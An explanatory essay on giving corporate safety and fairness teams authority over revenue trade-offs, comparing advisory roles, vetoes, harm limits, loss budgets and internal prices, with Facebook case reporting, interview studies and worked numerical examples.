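# Giving safety and fairness teams authority over revenue trade-offs inside companies

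## What does it mean for a safety or fairness team to have authority over revenue?

Many companies that build or run AI systems have safety or fairness teams, which work to reduce harm or discrimination from the company's products. Companies call these teams responsible AI, integrity, or trust and safety. Their work often costs money. A social network that shows fewer inflammatory posts may get fewer visits, and a lender that narrows the gap in approvals between groups may predict defaults slightly less well. In most companies, somebody outside the safety team decides whether to accept such a loss. Arrangements such as budgets for lost revenue, vetoes over releases and fixed limits on harm give the safety team part of that decision or restrict whoever makes it.

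Suppose a social network's safety team has built a change to the ranking formula, which orders the posts in a feed. In a test, the change cuts views of harmful posts by 10% and visits by 0.3%. The company must now decide whether to launch it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook faced a very similar choice that year.

### Who decides on a launch

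The answer depends partly on the goals the company set months earlier for the team that owns the feed. Many technology companies use "objectives and key results", in which a team writes down an aim and a few numbers that will count as reaching it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender systems, explains that pay and recognition may depend on those numbers. If daily visits are among the feed team's numbers, the 0.3% loss counts against that team, even though another team built the change.

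The company then runs an experiment, or A/B test, in which it gives the change to a random sample of users and compares them with a group still on the old version. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that launch tests usually last one to two weeks. That is long enough to detect a small drop in visits on a large platform, but generally too short to find out whether people who see fewer harmful posts keep using the site for longer.

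The results go to a launch review. Alex Roetter, a former head of engineering at Twitter, described this meeting to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Alex Roetter*. Executives met about once a week to review the live experiments and decide whether to shut each one down, expand it to more users, or launch it to everyone. Product and engineering ran the meeting. Legal, finance, and trust and safety did not always attend, and they had a minor role in the decision when they did.

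If the two teams still disagree, an executive who manages both decides, in some companies the chief executive. That person is usually responsible for growth as well as safety. So the safety team has built the change, measured it and argued for it without having the final say at any step.

### Decision rights and the burden of proof

The team lacks a decision right, which is the recognised power to settle a question inside a company rather than just be consulted on it. The idea comes from the economics of organisations. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) examines how firms assign such rights when information is hard to pass from one person to another. Fama and Jensen count the division of decision steps among people as one of the two central contracts of any organisation. For a product launch, those steps are roughly proposing, approving,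 carrying out and checking, and a safety team may have authority over one but not the others.

Whether the safety team should hold the approving step depends on how well that would solve two problems that Brickley, Smith and Zimmerman (2020), in *The Economics of Organizational Architecture*, say any assignment of rights has to solve. Authority should go to people who know enough to decide well, and those people need incentives to use it well. The safety team probably knows more than anyone else about what harmful posts do to users. It knows less about what 0.3% of visits is worth, and if nobody judges it on revenue, it has little reason to look for a cheaper fix. The feed team knows what a lost visit is worth, but its bonus gives it a reason to ignore the harm.

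A decision right also comes with a burden of proof, meaning a rule about who has to show what before the default outcome changes. One example is the use of guardrail metrics, which a product change may not worsen by more than a stated amount. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules behind Spotify's "shipping recommendation", a standard suggestion on whether to launch a change. A team that wants people to play more music might use podcast minutes as a guardrail, so that it does not succeed by taking listeners away from podcasts. The guardrail test assumes that the change has hurt podcasts by the full permitted margin or more, unless the data show otherwise. Spotify also runs a "deterioration" test, which assumes no harm and raises an alarm only if the data show some.

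The two tests can give different results for the ranking change. Suppose the company tolerates a loss of up to 0.5% of visits, and the experiment measures a loss of 0.3% with a standard error (the typical size of the random noise) of 0.1 percentage points. At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, the loss could plausibly be as large as 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.1, or about 0.46%, so the change passes the guardrail. With the same measured loss but a standard error of 0.15 points, the upper figure is about 0.55% and the change fails. The deterioration test raises an alarm in both cases, because even the lower end of the estimate is a loss.

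Here the guardrail protects visits, so it constrains the safety team. If the company adds views of harmful posts to the list of guardrail metrics, the same test constrains the feed team instead. Whoever writes the list therefore has a large influence on which team is constrained. Twitter's experiment reports covered user and revenue metrics, and Roetter said he never saw one that showed whether an experiment had spread the kind of content that moderators acted on.

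### The forms that authority can take

A safety team has the least authority when it can only give advice. It can tell a launch meeting that a ranking change is worth the lost revenue, but the people at the meeting are free to ignore it. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners, eight of whom worked at organisations with a board that reviews algorithms. Three of the eight boards had no decision power.

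Under required review, a launch has to wait until the safety team has examined it, but nobody has to follow the team's conclusion. For example, every new ranking formula might need a written safety assessment before the weekly meeting can discuss it. The team gains a guaranteed chance to examine each launch and some power to delay it. One finance interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that complex reviews take between two weeks and a month.

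A release veto is the power to stop or delay a launch until stated conditions are met. For example, a safety team might block a new video feed until tests show that it does not recommend self-harm content to teenagers. The other five boards in the interviews could make go/no-go decisions by majority, unanimity, consensus or the decision of the co-chairs, with the rule varying by board. A veto cannot force a good launch, so it does not help the team that wants its ranking change to go live.

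A harm limit does cover that case. It sets the maximum level of harm or disparity allowed in a product, whatever revenue that costs. If the limit is five harmful views in every 10,000 and the feed is at 5.5, the company has to adopt the ranking change, which would bring the feed down to 4.95, or get under the limit another way.

With a loss budget, the company fixes in advance how much revenue, engagement or accuracy the team may cause it to lose over a period. A team with a budget of 1% of visits for the half-year could use 0.3 points on the ranking change without asking anyone. The idea may be familiar to companies, because engineers already think about tolerated losses for their own purposes. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proposes a rule for launches such as code migrations, which bring technical benefits and should leave user metrics unchanged.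 The rule calculates an expected loss by multiplying the chance that a launch did damage by the average size of the damage if it did. The company blocks a launch if the expected loss is above 1%, has people review it from 0.3% up to 1%, and lets it go ahead below 0.3%. The 1% threshold reproduced an expert committee's verdicts on 17 past launches, of which the committee had blocked three. If the same thresholds applied to visits, the ranking change would be exactly at the threshold for review. However, the rule applies to one launch at a time, so it does not yet give a team a budget to use over a period.

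An internal price is a fixed sum that the company agrees to give up for each unit of harm avoided. At one cent per harmful view, a ranking change that prevents four billion such views a year is worth $40 million and goes live if it costs less than that. Such exchange rates are common in advertising. For example, *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) counts one conversion (such as a purchase) as ten clicks, and accepts a new auction policy only if it keeps at least 97% of the combined total. For guardrails in general, Alcain and colleagues suggest that a central board could set the exchange rates between metrics. But if the company also applies the price to launches that cause harm, a feature that is profitable enough can go live even if it causes a lot of harm.

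Finally, a resource share is a portion of computing power, staff or money reserved for safety work, such as a tenth of an AI developer's chips. The team can use it to build and test the ranking change, but it gives them no say over the launch.

The forms of authority differ in who has to make the case and who can override the team's ruling. An override is a decision by a more senior person or body to proceed against that ruling. The table shows the usual arrangement, but a company can write its rules differently.

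| Form | Who bears the burden of proof | Who can override |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The safety team has to persuade the decision-maker | Nobody needs to, since the decision-maker can ignore the advice |
| Required review | The product team has to submit its evidence, but the safety team still has to persuade | The decision-maker, once the review is complete |
| Release veto | The product team has to show that the launch meets the conditions | A named senior executive or the board |
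| Harm limit | The product team has to show that the product is under the limit | Whoever set the limit, by raising or suspending it |
| Loss budget | The safety team has to measure what it spends, and to argue only when it wants more | Whoever granted the budget, by cutting it or demanding approval for each item |
| Internal price | Whoever proposes a change has to show how much harm it avoids or causes | Whoever set the price |
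| Resource share | Whoever wants the resources back has to argue for them | The executives who allocate chips and staff |

A company can build overrides into its launch rules. The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses AI agents to propose, code and test changes to its recommendations, and *AgentX* (2026) describes how they treat guardrail metrics. Severe damage to a guardrail metric stops a change. Moderate damage sends the change to human review, where reviewers can approve it as an exception if the gain is large enough. The rules also combine several business goals into one score, so a fall in a single guardrail metric does not by itself stop a launch. This keeps false alarms from blocking good changes, but it also means that the protection a safety metric provides depends on the people who grant exceptions.

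A team's authority also depends on where it sits in the company. Banks commonly describe three "lines of defence". The first is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks day to day. The second is a separate risk or compliance function that checks them, and the third is internal audit. The two finance boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about fit the second-line pattern, because model risk officers served on them as part of their jobs and approval required consensus. A safety team that reports to the head of the feed is part of the first line, whatever it is called.

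A team's authority over revenue has little to do with the size of its own budget. Suppose the social network earns $10 billion a year and its revenue is proportional to visits. Then the ranking change costs $30 million a year. A safety team of 40 people at $400,000 each costs $16 million a year. The head of that team may control the whole $16 million without having any say over the $30 million, and doubling the staff would mostly produce more proposals to be rejected at the same launch meeting. An interviewee in the same study said that responsible-AI staff will have no impact without a budget, real authority and realistic plans.

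### Four levels at which a company pursues a number

Even a clear decision right covers only part of the machinery. Cunningham and colleagues separate four things that people can mean when they say that a platform "maximises" something:

- The topline objective is a total that the whole company or a team tries to move, such as daily users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.
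- The holdback objective is the difference that a team's work has made over six to twelve months. The company measures it against a holdout, a random group of users whom it keeps without the new features.
- The launch objective is what a single experiment has to show in its week or two.
- The value function objective is a term inside the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability that this user will click on this post, multiplied by a weight.

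Measures of quality or harm can appear at all four levels, and a safety team may have authority at one but not the others. Suppose it controls the weight on predicted quality in the ranking formula. Post A has a click probability of 0.3 and a quality score of 0.2, while post B has a click probability of 0.2 and a quality score of 0.5. With a weight of 1 on clicks and 0.5 on quality, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.45, so the higher-quality post ranks first. If the feed team then doubles the weight on clicks, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.65, so A ranks first even though the quality weight hasn't changed.

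A veto over individual launches has a different weakness, which is that small harms can add up without triggering it. Suppose the safety team may block any launch that raises harmful views by more than 0.5%. Twenty launches that each raise them by 0.2% would all pass, and together they would add about 4%. Platforms may make dozens or hundreds of ranking changes in a year, according to Moehring and colleagues, so twenty such launches is plausible. A long-running holdout would reveal the total if the company tracks harm in it, but somebody also needs the authority to act on the result.

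The team goals above the launch test can also lead a team to undo a decision. Suppose the safety team wins, and the ranking change goes live in March. In June, the feed team is short of its half-year target for visits. It can run a new experiment that removes the ranking change, find that visits rise by about 0.3%, and present that result as an improvement at the weekly launch meeting.

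## Why do teams that can only advise lose to product goals?

A safety team that can only advise is at a disadvantage because a launch test shows how much a safety measure lowers the product's main metrics, while the harm it would prevent is spread over many users and hard to quantify. If nobody has agreed in advance how large a drop is acceptable, product teams tend to treat any visible drop as a reason to reject or weaken the measure. Reporters obtained internal notes on two disputes at Facebook that show how this happens.

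### Two disputes at Facebook

In November 2020, Facebook staff posted the results of a series of experiments on the company's internal network. The work began with a survey asking users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower. Roose and colleagues report that in early tests this made objectionable posts less visible, but users also opened Facebook less often. Facebook counts these visits as "sessions", a number executives watch closely.

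According to the internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first test, but sessions held steady, and Facebook approved that version. There is no sign in the quoted summary that anyone asked how many lost sessions the first version's improvement was worth.

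Facebook disputed this impression. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to reporters had no authority over such decisions. His use of "solely" leaves open that time spent was the deciding factor among several. Staff had also proposed notifying users who had interacted with false news, and demoting pages whose posts attract large numbers of hateful comments. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that politics or lost usage had stopped either idea. He said the notices worked less well than hoped, and the demotions could punish publishers for what other people wrote. Those are ordinary reasons to reject a proposal, and it isn't clear from the reporting whose account is right.

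The other dispute concerned "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a score that Facebook adopted in 2018 to reward posts that set off conversation. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Facebook's data scientists later found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares.

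The integrity team focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the algorithm predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Reducing this boost cut the spread of false posts in early tests on civic and health content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to a test, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

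Facebook did accept some losses in engagement. When Zuckerberg announced the MSI change in 2018, he said he expected time spent on the site to fall, and it did. But the change also slowed a worrying decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Executives accepted less time spent to protect other engagement measures, whereas Stepanov's team could offer them only a reduction in false and divisive content in return for a loss.

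Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the integrity team existed to find and reduce such problems. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such topics.

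Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* reports that Facebook's integrity team had to explain any potential effect on growth and engagement before it could launch something new. The article draws on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Even when the team succeeded, the effect could be too small to matter. According to an internal report from October 2019, the feed amplified some posts hundreds of times, so demoting a harmful post by 90% might still leave it near the top. For example, if the feed had multiplied a post's reach by 300, the demotion would reduce that to 30.

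A different group at Facebook apparently had much more power. According to a document from December 2020, public policy staff, who dealt with elected officials, would "commonly veto launches" that badly hurt politically sensitive actors. Osborne replied that the team that sets content standards consults many parts of the company, including operations, engineering and human rights. If the document is accurate, though, Facebook let some people outside the product teams stop a launch but didn't give the integrity team that power. The documents come from a critic of the company and are better evidence of what employees wrote than of why executives decided as they did.

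### Why other teams undo a costly change

Sahar Massachi co-founded the Integrity Institute, a professional group for people who work on platform safety. He argues that a safety team will almost always have to reduce growth. He compares a platform's experiments to hill-climbing, a search method that makes small changes and keeps those that improve a score. For platforms, that score is mostly growth and engagement. After enough experiments, the platform is near its peak for growth, so a safety team trying to improve something else has to move it away from that peak.

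After that, every other team, like the feed team that was short of its half-year target, can gain by moving the settings back. Massachi argues that a team can undo a safety change without knowing it, because teams that try many small changes and keep the ones that raise growth will tend to restore the old settings.

The hill may also explain why weaker versions are so tempting. The ground near a smooth peak is almost flat, so a small step away lowers you very little, and the drop grows with roughly the square of the distance. Suppose demoting harmful posts at full strength reduces visits by 0.4%. Half strength then reduces them by about 0.1%, and if the benefit is proportional to strength, it keeps half the benefit for a quarter of the loss. At the next review, somebody can make the same argument for quarter strength, which reduces visits by only 0.025%. Facebook's second experiment fits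 this pattern, although it isn't a clean test because the team also changed which posts it demoted.

Massachi argues from practical experience and doesn't count how often teams reverse safety changes. The argument also depends on the platform being near its maximum long-term growth, which short launch tests can't establish.

### What safety staff describe

Interviews across the industry suggest that the problem isn't unique to Facebook. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They identified three barriers: launches took priority, ethics was hard to quantify, and reorganisations broke up the relationships that advisers depended on.

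Launches took priority partly because product managers controlled the time, staff and money that a fairness test requires. They resisted advice that would delay a release, and often asked for advice only after training the model, when major changes were hardest to make. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back a team that got in the way of a launch. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

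Ethics was hard to measure, and having the burden of proof made this worse for advisers. A doctoral student had interned at a large company that made its money from engagement. His team studied whether to slow the spread of some content, and its job was to find evidence strong enough to convince the company that it would lose more money by leaving the content alone than by slowing it. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

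That standard is hard to meet. Suppose a ranking change that reduces harmful posts would cost a social network $30 million a year in revenue. The safety team estimates that those posts cost the company between $5 million and $80 million a year through lost users, lawsuits and bad publicity. The team can't prove that the harm costs more than $30 million, so the change doesn't go live. If the feed team instead had to prove that the harm costs less than $30 million, it would also fail, and the change would go live. When the evidence is this uncertain, the team with the burden of proof loses. The standard also ignores any harm to users that doesn't cost the company money.

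Reorganisations hurt advisers more than they would hurt a team with formal powers. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, who worked in trust and safety, used to find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented results. A reorganisation can suddenly make that knowledge useless. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

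Formal procedures don't ensure that problems get fixed. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 AI ethics workers at eight companies and found that they had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness metric built into its company's A/B testing platform but found it harder to get people to act on it. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist joined the work on a major launch three months before it was due and learned that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today" when a fix would seriously hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk.

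Teams that can only advise are less likely to lose to product goals when there is legal risk. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A public scandal can also temporarily give ethics staff more control.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, studied successes instead of barriers. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Interviewees most often mentioned fear of bad press and regulators, and hardly mentioned explicit prices for harm. The researchers labeled some interview passages "Trade-offs are never explicit numbers of value", and the same label describes companies arguing about things like how long a team can work on a problem.

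The nearest thing to a loss budget in these interviews is a "time-box". An employee at a social media company would persuade a product team to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks, during which the team had to show that it was working on fairness. Product teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But they only had to show effort, not results, so a model could launch with the same problem it had at the start. Wang and colleagues recommend holding companies to account for empty ethics statements, teaching ethics differently, changing corporate structures and incentives, and doing research that fits companies' needs. None of these recommendations includes a budget for lost revenue or a stated value for a trade-off. We can't conclude much from this about whether such budgets work, because the researchers asked what had succeeded in the past and few companies seem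 to have tried one.

The interviews can't show how often advisers lose. That would take a list of their proposals with the cost and outcome of each, and no study here has one. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a change even though it exceeds the threshold on a bias metric, which would be a useful start. The interviews also give mostly one side of the argument. Twelve of the 26 participants had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions.

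The samples are also small and partly self-selected. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the results in either direction, because people who left after a dispute may be more eager to talk, while those who saw the worst cases may be the least free to do so.

### More formal roles, but little say over costs

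Newer research suggests that companies have become more organised about responsible AI without changing who decides on its cost. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Studies since 2023 describe more specialised jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards than earlier ones. Yet more than 120 of the 161 report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and many describe leaders resisting this work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

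The figure of 120 is weaker evidence than it may seem. The typical study in the review interviewed about 27 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, and the field is small enough that some people have probably taken part in several studies. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Still, the finding recurs across six years and many kinds of company, so it is unlikely to come only from a few bitter former employees.

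*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes the same gap in user safety work. Its participants said that the teams who identify risks are disconnected from the people with enough authority to make strategic decisions. Executives had significant influence even over individual moderation decisions, and staff then had to carry out or justify decisions they had no say in.

Executives are not very confident that their companies would bear the cost of responsible AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* reports a 2023 survey with Boston Consulting Group of 1,240 respondents at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Fewer than half thought their organisation was prepared to invest adequately to comply with responsible-AI initiatives. The survey explained "invest" as "reduce revenue, increase costs", so the result may overstate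 companies' willingness to give up revenue. A company that would hire ten more reviewers but never accept a drop in sales could still receive a positive answer.

### The case for staying an adviser

Some safety staff think more formal power would make them less effective. "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel", one participant told Wang and colleagues, explaining that a team has to compromise if it doesn't want product teams to ignore it. Nine of the 16 participants said companies are far more likely to adopt measures that are easy to implement. Advisers therefore look for easy fixes and for ways to present a fairness problem as a quality problem. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" almost entirely, and told product teams she was there to help them build a better product.

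This approach probably does get more proposals adopted. A product team that expects a veto has a reason to involve the safety team late or not at all, but an adviser who seems helpful may hear about a project while it is still easy to change. Safety and product goals also conflict less than people assume. A trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that engineers often feared fairness measures would make their models less accurate, but that he hadn't seen this happen.

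However, the number of adopted proposals is a poor measure of success, because advisers choose what to propose. A team that asks only for changes that don't interfere with product goals will rarely be refused. The participant who preferred to be a steering wheel also admitted that with this approach "you're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach". Advice may well be the best arrangement for easy fixes, but the hard cases are those where the product loses something.

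The other argument for leaving the decision with product managers is that they know more about the costs. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought they were most useful when supplying good analysis, and that they lacked the background to make the final decision. One of them, the applied scientist whose findings were not going to matter, was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and cost-efficient.

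That argument is strong on how much a safety measure would hurt the business. A product manager may know that a half-second delay will drive away a large customer, or that a filter will break another feature, and a safety team with a veto could easily miss both. The argument is weaker on whether to accept those losses, because that also depends on the harm the measure would prevent. A company could ask product managers to estimate the losses and still let somebody else decide whether to accept them.

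More authority also wouldn't fix everything that holds safety work back. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes how researchers joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits. They found a more pressing problem, which was that many practitioners felt disconnected from the process and resisted it. The paper covers a single organisation and warns against generalising from it. But if engineers don't believe a review applies to their model, they may answer its questions incompletely, and a safety team with a veto may then approve a launch it would otherwise have stopped.

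## How does a budget for lost revenue work?

*Why Facebook's Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money* (Walk, 2021) proposes letting the team "spend" a set sum each year in lost revenue without having to defend each decision. The team wouldn't have to use all of it, since some improvements cost nothing or even make money. Walk, a former head of consumer product at YouTube, feared that companies would otherwise let such teams study a product's harms but forbid any change that hurt business metrics.

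Walk had once put off this kind of work himself. When Google's leadership asked YouTube to earn more money as well as grow, he took staff off a project to improve the comments, which were full of name-calling and profanity. Everyone wanted better comments, but the project was delayed because it wasn't tied to a top-level metric such as revenue or uploads.

### Why agree on the sum in advance

Product heads are more likely to agree on a total for the year's losses during annual planning than to accept the losses one launch at a time. During planning, nobody knows yet which measures the safety team will come up with. The heads of the feed, video and messaging might each expect to bear about a third of the losses, and all three benefit if the company avoids a scandal. By the time of a launch meeting, everyone knows which product will lose. If a ranking change will reduce visits to the feed by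 0.3%, the head of the feed has a strong reason to fight it, and the other two have little reason to defend it.

Setting the budget in advance works less well when one product obviously causes most of the harm. The head of a feed that brings in 80% of revenue can guess that most of the losses will fall on the feed, and may oppose the budget in January as he would have opposed the ranking change in March. The company can weaken that opposition by lowering a product's targets by the amount the safety team spends on it. A feed team that had to raise visits by 2% would then have to raise them by only 1.7%, and would have less reason to undo the ranking change later.

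A budget also changes what the safety team has to prove. In the earlier example, the team had to show that harmful posts cost the company more than $30 million a year, but its estimate ranged from $5 million to $80 million. With a budget, it only has to decide whether the ranking change is a better use of the money than its other ideas. This is easier because some errors don't affect the comparison. If the team overestimates the benefit of every measure by a factor of three, for example, it still ranks them in the same order.

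A budget appeals to executives because it limits how much revenue they can lose. They may suspect that the safety team cares too little about revenue, and they can't check all of its claims. Economists call this a delegation problem, in which a principal hands decisions to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. According to the economist Kleiner, a large literature since Holmström's 1977 work has studied when to restrict such an agent to a range of choices, and economists have used the results to explain why managers face spending caps.

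*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that when decisions are numerous and independent, a single cap across them gives the principal (here, the executives) almost the best possible result. The safety team might want to give up more revenue on every measure than executives would. But under a fixed total, spending more on one measure leaves less for the others, so the team has to use its knowledge to pick the best ones. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) uses a different model, in which the principal doesn't know what the agent wants and prepares for the worst case. A budget can be the best contract in that model because agents with different preferences all end up acting as if they shared the principal's.

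These conditions won't always hold. A social network may make hundreds of ranking changes a year, but an election or a war can make many safety measures urgent at once, so the decisions aren't fully independent. An AI developer with two major releases a year makes too few decisions for good and bad luck to average out. A cap also does little to correct a team's priorities. If the team cares more about spam than executives do and less about self-harm, it may spend the right total but put too much of it toward reducing spam and too little toward preventing self-harm.

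### Choosing what to fund

Suppose the safety team has a list of possible measures. Measure 1 would lose c₁ in revenue and prevent b₁ harms, measure 2 would lose c₂ and prevent b₂, and so on. For each measure the team chooses x, which is 1 if it adopts the measure and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget of B, its problem is to

maximise b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ≤ B.

Take a company with quarterly revenue of $2 billion and a budget of 0.5%, or $10 million. Its safety team has four ideas:

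| Measure | Lost revenue | Harms prevented | Cost per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 40,000 | $50 |
| B | $5 million | 60,000 | $83 |
| C | $6 million | 30,000 | $200 |
| D | $3 million | 24,000 | $125 |

A, B and D together use up the $10 million and prevent 124,000 harms. No other combination the team can afford prevents as many.

Suppose the company instead has a rule that no single launch may lose more than $1 million. That rule blocks all four measures, including A, which prevents harm at the lowest cost. But it would allow 30 launches that each lose $900,000 and each prevent 1,000 harms, for a total loss of $27 million at $900 per harm. The rule also gives the team a reason to split A into three smaller launches, which would be more work for the same result.

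A harm limit turns the problem around. The company keeps as much revenue as it can while holding harm to at most h, which means that it has to

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … subject to H − (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …) ≤ h,

where H is the harm that would occur without any of the measures. If H is 200,000 harms a quarter and the limit is 76,000, the company has to prevent at least 124,000. The cheapest way to do so is again A, B and D.

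An internal price per harm avoided connects the budget and the harm limit. At $150 per harm, the 24,000 harms that D prevents are worth $3.6 million, so D is worth the $3 million it costs. C prevents harms worth $4.5 million but costs $6 million, so the company turns it down. D is the most expensive funded measure per harm avoided, at $125, and C would cost $200, so the company would choose A, B and D at any price between those two. A $10 million budget therefore implies a price in that range, even if no executive names one. It implies a range instead of a single price because the team can't adopt a fraction of a measure. Mathematicians call this kind of price a Lagrange multiplier or shadow price. For a harm limit, it is the revenue that the company could keep by tolerating one more harm. For a budget, it is the inverse, the number of extra harms that one more dollar would prevent.

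The rules give different answers once the company's forecasts turn out to be wrong. Suppose the team learns before launch that B will cost $10 million instead of $5 million:

| Rule | Measures adopted | Lost revenue | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of $10 million | A and C | $8 million | 130,000 |
| Limit of 76,000 harms | A, B and D | $15 million | 76,000 |
| Price of $150 per harm | A and D | $5 million | 136,000 |

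The budget protects the company from an unexpectedly large loss, and the limit protects users from an unexpectedly large harm. The price caps neither the total loss nor the total harm, but it stops the company from paying more than $150 to prevent one harm. Under the budget, the team funds C instead of D, even though C costs more per harm prevented, because C uses more of the money and A and C together prevent 70,000 harms, compared with 64,000 for A and D.

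Many platforms already use something close to an internal price. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give quality substantial weight when ranking posts, which implies they sacrifice some engagement, at least in the short run. But if the feed team can change those weights whenever it likes, they don't entitle the safety team to anything.

When the team can't fund C, the budget may become an upper limit. An executive who might have approved C on its merits if there were no budget can now tell the team that it has already had its $10 million. The company can reduce this risk by stating in writing that the budget is what the team may lose without permission, and that it can still ask for more. The team would then advise on C and decide on A, B and D itself. Executives will probably still come to see $10 million as the proper amount to spend on safety. That is a drawback, but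 a team that can only advise might not get A, B or D either.

### What the company has to decide

The example covers a single quarter, but safety measures usually last longer. If A, B and D stay live and their costs don't fade, they will lose $10 million every quarter. If the company charges those losses to the budget each time, they use up the whole allowance, and the team can't launch anything else that loses money unless it switches something off. If the company charges each measure only in the quarter when it launches, the team can add another $10 million of continuing losses every quarter. After two years, the company would be losing $80 million a quarter, or 4% of revenue, which is far above the cap executives thought they were agreeing to. A compromise is to charge each measure for a year and then treat its cost as part of normal business. The loss after two years would then be $20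 million a quarter.

The company also has to choose a unit for the budget. A social network can often measure visits more precisely than revenue in a short test, and lenders may prefer to count lost accuracy. The choice affects whom the team protects. Losing visits from countries where advertisers pay little costs the company little, so a budget in dollars makes it easier to protect users there than a budget in visits does.

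Whether the team gets credit for gains also matters. Walk worried that a budget would reinforce the idea that fairness comes at the expense of revenue. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees thought people who see responsible AI as a compromise lack imagination. If a spam filter earns an extra $1 million and the company adds that to the budget, the team has a reason to look for profitable fixes as well as costly ones.

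Walk suggested a yearly budget. A shorter period lets executives correct a bad decision sooner, but a team that loses its unspent money every quarter will be tempted to use it up on whatever is ready. Letting the team carry money over avoids this. A team that expects an election in the autumn could save half of its spring allowance for emergency limits on resharing. But executives may take a large unspent balance as a sign that the team doesn't need the money, so the company might cap the carryover at one quarter's budget.

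The head of the safety team has to have the right to spend the budget. If a vice-president approves each item, the team can once again only give advice, and the vice-president has a new reason to say no. Executives can still ask for a record of what the team did. If they find that a $5 million measure prevented almost nothing, they can cut the next budget, which gives the team a reason to spend carefully.

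Product teams may charge unrelated losses to the budget. Suppose visits to the feed fall by 1% in the month when the ranking change goes live, mostly because of a school holiday and an unpopular redesign, and the head of the feed would like to blame the whole drop on safety. The company can prevent most of this by charging only the difference between users who have the safety change and a holdout group that doesn't, and by having analysts who work for neither team calculate it. Their estimate will still contain some error, which can be large compared with a small budget. The company should also test the redesign and the safety change separately, because nobody can tell their effects apart if every user gets both. A feed team might also label a change it already wanted, such as removing low-quality videos, as a safety measure so that somebody else's budget pays for it.

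Other teams can undermine a budget even when the accounts are honest. Walk pointed out that they might make up for the lost revenue with changes that cause different harms. For example, an ads team that is $10 million short could show more ads to teenagers. Teams might also stop worrying about harm because it has become the safety team's job. Walk thought companies might end up with something like carbon offsets, where each product team manages its own responsibility budget and trades with the others. If the video team can prevent a harm for $50 and the feed team needs $200, the feed team could pay the video team to do more. The company would prevent more harm for the same money, but people who use only the feed would be no safer.

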